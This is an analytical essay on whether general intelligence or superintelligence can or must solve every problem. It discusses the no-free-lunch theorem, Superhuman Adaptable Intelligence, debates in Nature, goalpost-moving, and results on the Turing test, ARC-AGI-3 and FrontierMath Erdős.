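She would probably guess that plain brown mushrooms are edible, because edibility seems to depend on colour. But each of the four kinds could be edible or poisonous, so there are 16 possible forests. What she has learned rules out 14 of them. Plain brown mushrooms are edible in one of the remaining two and poisonous in the other. If all 16 forests are equally likely, she has a 50% chance of being right, and so does someone who always guesses against the pattern.

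The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every method of learning. If you average over all possible problems, weighted equally, no method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. A method can do better than chance on some problems only by doing worse on others. The best-known version of the theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about searching for the best option rather than learning from examples.

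Counting all problems equally is a very strong assumption. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern, so past cases don't help predict the next one. In real forests, however, mushrooms that look alike often belong to related species, which often contain the same poisons. If the forest where colour shows whether a mushroom is poisonous is nine times as likely as the alternative, the forager's guess is right 90% of the time, and her rival's opposite guess is right 10% of the time. Legg and Hutter's measure also avoids equal weighting by giving simple environments more weight.

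The French AI researcher François Chollet had used the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence before LeCun did, in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He claimed that a mind is always adapted to particular kinds of problem. In a 2019 paper he pointed out that the theorem counts every possible problem equally, whereas the problems that matter in our universe are a special selection. He still thought that human intelligence was general only "in a limited sense".

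Chollet's qualification matters for superintelligence because the theorem allows a machine to be better than people at every problem that anyone has faced or will face. The machine would have to do worse than people on other problems, but these could all be patternless ones that never come up.

### Counting what a mind can represent

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) give a second mathematical reason for calling people specialised. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the unimaginably many possible functions. A function here is any rule that gives an output for each input.

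The numbers are easy to work out for a small case. Suppose a hospital has a form with 30 yes/no questions, and a rule for deciding from the answers whether to admit the patient:

1. There are 2³⁰ ways to fill in the form, or 1,073,741,824.
2. A rule gives a yes or a no for each of these, so there are 2^(2^30) possible rules. That number has about 323 million digits.
3. A system that has only a million bits for everything it knows can be in at most 2^1,000,000 different states.
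4. So it can represent at most 2^1,000,000 of the rules, a number with about 301,000 digits.

The system can represent almost none of the possible rules. They outnumber the rules it can represent by a factor with more than 322 million digits.

More memory helps only when the form is short. A table with an answer for every way of filling in the 30-question form takes 2³⁰ bits, about 134 megabytes, so a phone could store any one of the rules. For a form with 300 questions, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. LeCun has made this argument about vision, imagining that the brain receives a million yes/no signals from the eyes.

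This limits every finite machine as much as it limits people. A computer with a billion times the memory of a human brain could also represent almost none of the functions that take 300 inputs. So if the argument proves that people aren't general, it also proves that no machine ever will be, and we can't use it to judge which of the two is more general.

It also shares a weakness with the no-free-lunch theorem: it counts useless functions as well as useful ones. Under almost any of the hospital's possible rules, changing one trivial answer on the form, such as whether the patient came by bus, would change the decision about half the time. Such a rule would be useless to doctors, who want rules they can state in a few lines. A million bits is enough for a great many of those.

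Goldfeder and colleagues say that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. But anyone can understand a patternless table of a billion answers, and the only problem is that it is too long to remember. That limit on memory is very different from the limit McGinn claims, which is that people can't form the concepts they would need to explain consciousness.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

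Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that evolution made people good at what helped their ancestors survive, such as seeing, walking and planning. Engineers found it much easier to build a computer that plays chess than a robot that walks, even though we think of walking as easy and chess as hard. Bats navigate by echoes far better than people can. Humanity can train someone for almost any job, but there are limits to how good that person can become. According to the paper, even Magnus Carlsen is "not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards.

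This last claim replaces one comparison with another. Carlsen is bad at chess compared with the best programs, which may themselves be bad compared with the programs of 2040. Nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows how close any player is to perfect play. If losing to a better player makes someone bad at chess, we may never know whether any player is good.

Goldfeder and colleagues think the field needs a better goal than AGI. They propose that a useful definition of the goal must be:

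- **feasible**, so that what it describes is possible in principle;
- **consistent**, so that anything it calls "general" really is general;
- **assessable**, so that researchers can measure their progress.

Goldfeder and colleagues find fault with almost every existing definition of artificial general intelligence. They reject definitions that cover every computable task as infeasible, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem and partly because a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves practically none for each. They consider definitions that refer to human abilities inconsistent because, in their view, people aren't general. They say the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

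The energy argument doesn't work as stated, because one method can cover infinitely many tasks if they have something in common. Long multiplication, for example, works for any two whole numbers, and nobody has to learn it again for each pair. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help, but warn that learning unrelated ones can make a system worse at each.

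They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure success by how quickly it learns. It doesn't have to be good at everything at once, and they would rather have one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry.

Taken literally, SAI fails the paper's own criterion of feasibility. People can play noughts and crosses, and a careful player never loses, so a machine could do better only by moving faster. The abstract has a milder version that avoids this problem by covering only "anything important that we can do". The tasks that people can't do are a bigger problem. A tool that always told programmers correctly whether a program will stop would be extremely useful, but no machine can provide it. Nothing can therefore be an SAI if it must be able to learn *every* useful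 task, and if it needs to learn only some of them, someone has to decide which.

SAI is more consistent than the definitions it is meant to replace, if only because it doesn't claim to be general. Still, Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Chollet for wanting to measure progress against human intelligence, even though half of their own definition is about exceeding humans.

Suppose one machine learns to diagnose a new disease in a day and to play a new card game in ten days, while another takes ten days to learn the diagnosis and one to learn the game. Their average learning time is the same, but most people would call the first the better learner because diseases matter more. Measuring how long each machine takes isn't enough to rank them, because you also have to decide how important each task is.

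Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined utility or said how to determine importance. They mention economic value and social agreement as options, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. But the choice matters to their argument because it determines which machine ranks highest. If importance means economic value, their objection to OpenAI, that the list of tasks keeps growing, also applies to them. They could reasonably reply that researchers can test a sample of new tasks instead of the whole list, but OpenAI could give the same reply.

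Speed also needs to be corrected for the machine's prior knowledge, because a machine that has already memorised a task will appear to learn it instantly. Chollet's 2019 definition accounts for this by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills relative to its built-in knowledge and its experience. SAI's one-line metric does not include this correction.

Learning speed is worth measuring, but the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. No machine can learn quickly at everything, so SAI would be impossible without its restriction to important tasks. Other definitions also restrict the tasks, to those people can do or those people get paid for. It is hard to see why such a restriction should disqualify them but not SAI.

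### The *Nature* comment

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by four researchers at the University of California San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that the large language models behind today's chatbots already have general intelligence. They call the view that nothing has general intelligence, not even people, coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI, and set it aside. They therefore assume, contrary to LeCun, that people have general intelligence.

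Lead author Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues think general intelligence doesn't require perfection or universality, according to Erika Johnson's article for their university. Their reasons are that even experts make mistakes in their own fields and that nobody can do every mental task. They also think general intelligence doesn't have to work like a human mind or surpass one. Chen told Johnson that many people wrongly expect AGI to mean "knowing everything, solving every problem", which no individual can do.

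This is the usual reply to the argument from unsolvable problems, but applied to general intelligence, which Chen complains people often confuse with superintelligence. His point is strong against anyone who expects a general intelligence to do more than any person can. It doesn't settle what a *super*intelligence must be able to do, and he doesn't claim that it does.

Chen and colleagues look for breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They sort the evidence into three levels. The first is roughly what it takes to hold an adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. They think the best language models have reached the first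 two levels, and point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

Chen and colleagues start from the definition of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It isn't clear whether "a human" means humanity as a whole or a typical person. If it means humanity, no individual qualifies, because nobody can do almost everything that people do, from organic chemistry to writing Finnish poetry to flying a helicopter. A machine can meet the typical-person standard without matching any expert. This second reading fits the rest of the argument better, because Chen and colleagues keep comparing machines with individuals.

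You can also think that people are general problem solvers but machines aren't yet. Hassabis, who had just defended human generality, said at Davos in January that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

### Look-up tables and black boxes

Some critics accept that machines can do what Chen and colleagues say, but deny that this makes them intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, revived an old objection to the Turing test. A gigantic table that listed a good answer to everything anyone might type would do as well as a person at any typed task, but no one would call it intelligent. Maudlin thinks we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's behaviour because we know that other people produce their behaviour in much the same way as we do, but that we have no such reason in the case of a computer.

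Maudlin accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible 100-character messages using only 26 letters and a space. The table's size doesn't affect his point that behaviour alone can't define intelligence, but it does mean that no actual machine answers new questions well by looking everything up. It must use patterns that many questions share. The dispute is then about whether using such patterns counts as intelligence, which the table doesn't settle.

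In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but people built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. According to Vannacci, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to call them intelligent. He would want evidence of behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

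Vannacci's test makes intelligence depend on our ignorance. If neuroscientists one day explained every thought in terms of neurons, people would presumably still be intelligent. And a machine whose designers understood it completely could never pass the test, however much better than people it became. Vannacci could exempt people because we got the idea of intelligence from them, but then the test would treat machines differently from the start. *Nature* also published *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), which makes the related argument that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching instead of real thought.

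Other critics object to how Chen and colleagues use their terms. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that they define general intelligence by what people can do, then accuse opponents of "anthropocentric bias" for thinking it requires a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to AGI. The philosopher Martin Peterson, however, found their comment fairly convincing.

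### Other meanings of "general"

Psychologists have used "general intelligence" in another sense for over a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to this work. People can have general intelligence in this sense even if LeCun is right, because *g* describes how people's scores on different mental tests correlate, not how many of all possible problems they can solve.

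Neither Hassabis nor LeCun had changed his position much by May 2026. The Decoder reported that Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun said current AI wasn't intelligent.

In June, Genewein and colleagues put the two ideas that Hassabis had accused LeCun of confusing on a single scale. Human-level AGI is one point on it, superintelligence is further along, and "Universal AI" is the theoretical end, so a system can be nearer to or further from universal intelligence. A machine can be well ahead of people on this scale without reaching the end. No machine can reach the end, because no computer can run AIXI, the agent that Legg and Hutter put at the top of their measure.

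## From 1979: what counts as moving the goalposts

Two books first published in 1979 describe how people stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of artificial intelligence, the writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as play good draughts, many critics said it wasn't thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted a saying he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." People now call this tendency the AI effect.

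Hofstadter described an opposite habit in the same book. Early enthusiasts for computer chess expected a machine to become world champion within ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. One of them, Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, made his forecast in 1957, but it took 40 years for a machine to beat the world champion in a match.

Examples of the AI effect are easy to find, but they don't prove that anyone argued unfairly. The critics McCorduck described may have been different people each time, and a critic who never considered draughts a test of intelligence hasn't changed his mind if he is unimpressed when a program wins at it. Sometimes we also learn from a program's success that a task takes less intelligence than we thought.

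### Raising the bar and lowering it

Sceptics can move the goalposts by raising the standard after a machine has met it, but advocates can also move them by lowering the standard so that they can declare success. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that the model had only found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but calling it a solution to an open problem lowers the standard.

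Four questions help to tell a fair revision from an unfair one:

1. Did the people who changed the criterion state the old one in advance?
2. Did the machine meet it?
3. Is there a reason for the change that doesn't depend on the result?
4. Would people pass the new test?

Sceptics have made the standard stricter after a success only if someone had stated a criterion and a machine had met it. A good test of a reason for changing the criterion is whether that reason would have been just as strong if the machine had failed.

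People should pass a test of human-level ability, because a test they fail measures something else. A test of superintelligence should be hard enough that people fail it, and it is too easy if ordinary experts pass. But a machine's failure on a test that people also fail can't show that the machine is behind people.

### Chess in 1997

The mathematician Claude Shannon predicted in 1950 that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. Hofstadter went further in 1979, predicting that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent rather than just a chess player.

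In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined around 200 million positions per second and could only play chess. In 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter had already said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

Hofstadter had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, although stating a criterion and then dropping it sounds like an example of the AI effect. His criterion rested on the prediction that a machine would need general intelligence to play superb chess, and Deep Blue proved that prediction wrong.

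The objection that Deep Blue was too narrow also didn't depend on who won, because Deep Blue was just as narrow when it lost the 1996 match. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers could do well at intelligence tests and draughts while lacking the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People easily pass a test that requires a range of skills, since nearly everyone can hold a conversation, cook a meal and find the way home.

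It would have been unfair to say that Deep Blue wasn't really good at chess because it didn't play perfectly. Kasparov didn't either.

### The Turing test in 2025

Turing gave figures in advance too. In 1950 he predicted that in about 50 years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, let people talk for five minutes with either a machine or a person. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, but they judged real humans to be human only 67% of the time. In a 2025 study, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, Jones and Bergen used an arrangement closer to Turing's, with a machine and a person in the same game:

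| Machine | Interrogators chose the machine | They chose the real person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to act like a human | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to act like a human | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. Anyone who took his figures as the test of machine intelligence should therefore either accept that GPT-4.5 passed or give a reason for changing the test.

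There are some good reasons. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, although it is much better at almost everything else, so the test must depend heavily on how human a machine tries to seem. Jones and Bergen had already concluded in 2024 that style and emotional tone mattered more than intelligence in the usual sense. The look-up table objection that Maudlin revived is older still. None of these reasons was an excuse made up after GPT-4.5 succeeded.

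Any replacement for the test also has to be fair. One commenter on the study thought nobody should say AI had passed the Turing test until it did so under stricter conditions. Longer conversations seem reasonable. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. Kapor can therefore reject the five-minute result without moving the goalposts. But it would be unfair to require a machine to convince interrogators 90% of the time in a test like the one from 2024, because real people managed only 67%.

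The people who competed against GPT-4.5 did even worse. Interrogators identified them as the human only 27% of the time, but that doesn't mean they weren't intelligent.

### ARC-AGI in 2026

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some hidden rule changes them, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The idea was to use puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, out of between two and ten who tried each one. (So "people can solve all of it" is true of a group, and not necessarily of any one person.)

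ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the foundation ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March 2026, it reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

In September GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores. The difference came from the harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

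| Harness | What the model carries forward | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. Its memory therefore affected the score far more than its reasoning effort did.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter may be fairer for comparing a model with people, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves. In a dispute about OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but harnesses built specially for the test were not (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote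 to *GPT-6 Astra* that it had changed two settings, and said that the changes didn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. So its claim that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is fair for one of the two harnesses, as long as readers know which one.

The most widely shared comparison was unfair because the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

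The Next Web also describes OpenAI as having declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. If that is right, OpenAI lowered its own standard, because its charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and games without instructions can't show that a system meets that definition. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader collection of tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.9.

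After Astra scored 99.9% on a test with AGI in its name, ARC Prize congratulated OpenAI but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so it was not raising the bar, though it could easily look that way. It also gave a reason that doesn't depend on Astra's score, which is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

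ARC Prize's position on efficiency was more vulnerable, because it expected machines to go on needing more actions than people even after they learned to win. It had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admitted that it had guessed wrong, whereas a determined sceptic could have claimed that efficiency never mattered.

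Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The list gives one figure per model, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

ARC Prize will now need a harder test, and says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Few people have made a major innovation, and nobody has redesigned their own brain. If the next test includes tasks like these, a machine's failure will no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have. Chen and colleagues similarly complain about industry leaders who, as Johnson reports, require machines to make revolutionary discoveries that we don't require of individual humans.

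### The demand for every answer

The usual definitions of superintelligence mostly compare machines with people, so requiring a superintelligence to answer every question is a different standard. But nobody has shown that any machine far exceeds the best people in practically every field, so the demand isn't a reaction to a machine meeting the usual standard. Some critics made similar arguments years ago, when machines were much weaker, and haven't changed their standard. A sceptic who used to accept a comparison with people, and starts demanding omniscience as machines get close to meeting it, is moving the goalposts.

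The theorems of Gödel and Turing establish only that nothing, people included, can meet the demand to solve unsolvable problems. They might look like a respectable reason for the demand because they don't depend on anything machines have done recently. But as Yampolskiy argued in his reply to Walsh, the fact that nothing can meet a demand is no reason to make it of a superintelligence.

So the demand is unreasonable even when nobody has moved it.

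The sceptic has a better defence, which is that the promoters started it. Hassabis used to describe DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". If he meant that literally, he was wrong, because "everything else" includes the halting problem. A sceptic is entitled to hold promoters to what they promise. If a promoter later explains that "everything" only meant "a great deal", he is lowering the bar, unless he can show that he meant this all along. (Hassabis could reasonably say that nobody takes a slogan so literally.)

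This defence works only against people who made the promise, and it shows only that the promise was false. In 1957 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver. It could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles, but it could not solve problems in general. Critics were right to object to the name, but the program had still solved the puzzles. Similarly, a machine advertised as able to solve every problem could fail to do so and still be far more intelligent than anyone who believed the advertisement.

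### Sixty-eight open problems

A collection of unsolved mathematics problems makes it easy to confuse what people can't do with what a machine can't do. Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, who died in 1996. When the research organisation Epoch AI announced its new test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 652 of them were unsolved. Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a leading journal.

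One of these problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to the same total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is 7 instead of 8. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers with this property. If you start at 1 and keep doubling, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős suspected that it could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large n is.

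In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra also found that Erdős's suspicion from 1931 was wrong, but this didn't count because it cost $405.

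Bloom chose these problems because nobody had solved them, so every mathematician alive would have scored zero when the test began. Astra's score of 3% is low, but failing the other 66 problems can't put it below people who hadn't solved them either.

To see how misleading the selection can be, imagine 100 problems. People solve 60 of them, and a machine working alone can solve 40, spread evenly over the ones people find possible and impossible:

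| | People solved it | People failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine solves it | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Machine fails | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A test of open problems uses only the 40 that people failed. The machine wins that test by 16 to 0, although it is worse than people overall. Its 24 failures on the test don't count against it, because people failed those problems too. Its weakness shows in the 36 problems that people solved and it can't, all of which the test leaves out.

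The First Proof project is a better test of whether machines are behind mathematicians, because it uses problems that people have solved but whose solutions they haven't published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Unlike Astra's 66, the other three count against the systems because people had solved them, though each problem came from the research of a specialist who already knew the area well.

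Astra's failures are also weak evidence of what it could do with more time or money. In less formal attempts with larger budgets, it solved three of the 66 problems, including the one from 1931. It solved two of these in only one attempt out of three, so a single failed attempt didn't mean that a problem was beyond it. These experiments and the official run together cost more than $220,000.

Writing the proof in Lean can be a further obstacle. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

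Some of the 68 may even be impossible. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that the usual axioms might not settle which. If they don't, a score of 100% would require a proof that doesn't exist.

Solving two of the problems doesn't make Astra a superintelligence either. Mathematicians regularly solve problems that everyone before them failed to solve. Noga Alon of Princeton has solved dozens of Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine, and nobody calls him a superintelligence. A test for superintelligence that requires solving only a couple of open problems is too easy, because people already pass it. It also covers only mathematics, whereas the definitions require a machine to do better than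 people in nearly every field.

Two solutions may be enough to put Astra ahead of most individual mathematicians at this task. Testing this would require giving mathematicians the same 68 problems and three days for each, or 204 days of work per person. Most would probably solve none, but nobody has run this test, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can turn out to need only a small change to a known method.

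*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. If a future system solved 60 of the 68 in a few days, without having seen the solutions, that would be strong evidence that it far surpasses human mathematicians in this part of mathematics. The eight it missed would count against it only if people could solve them.
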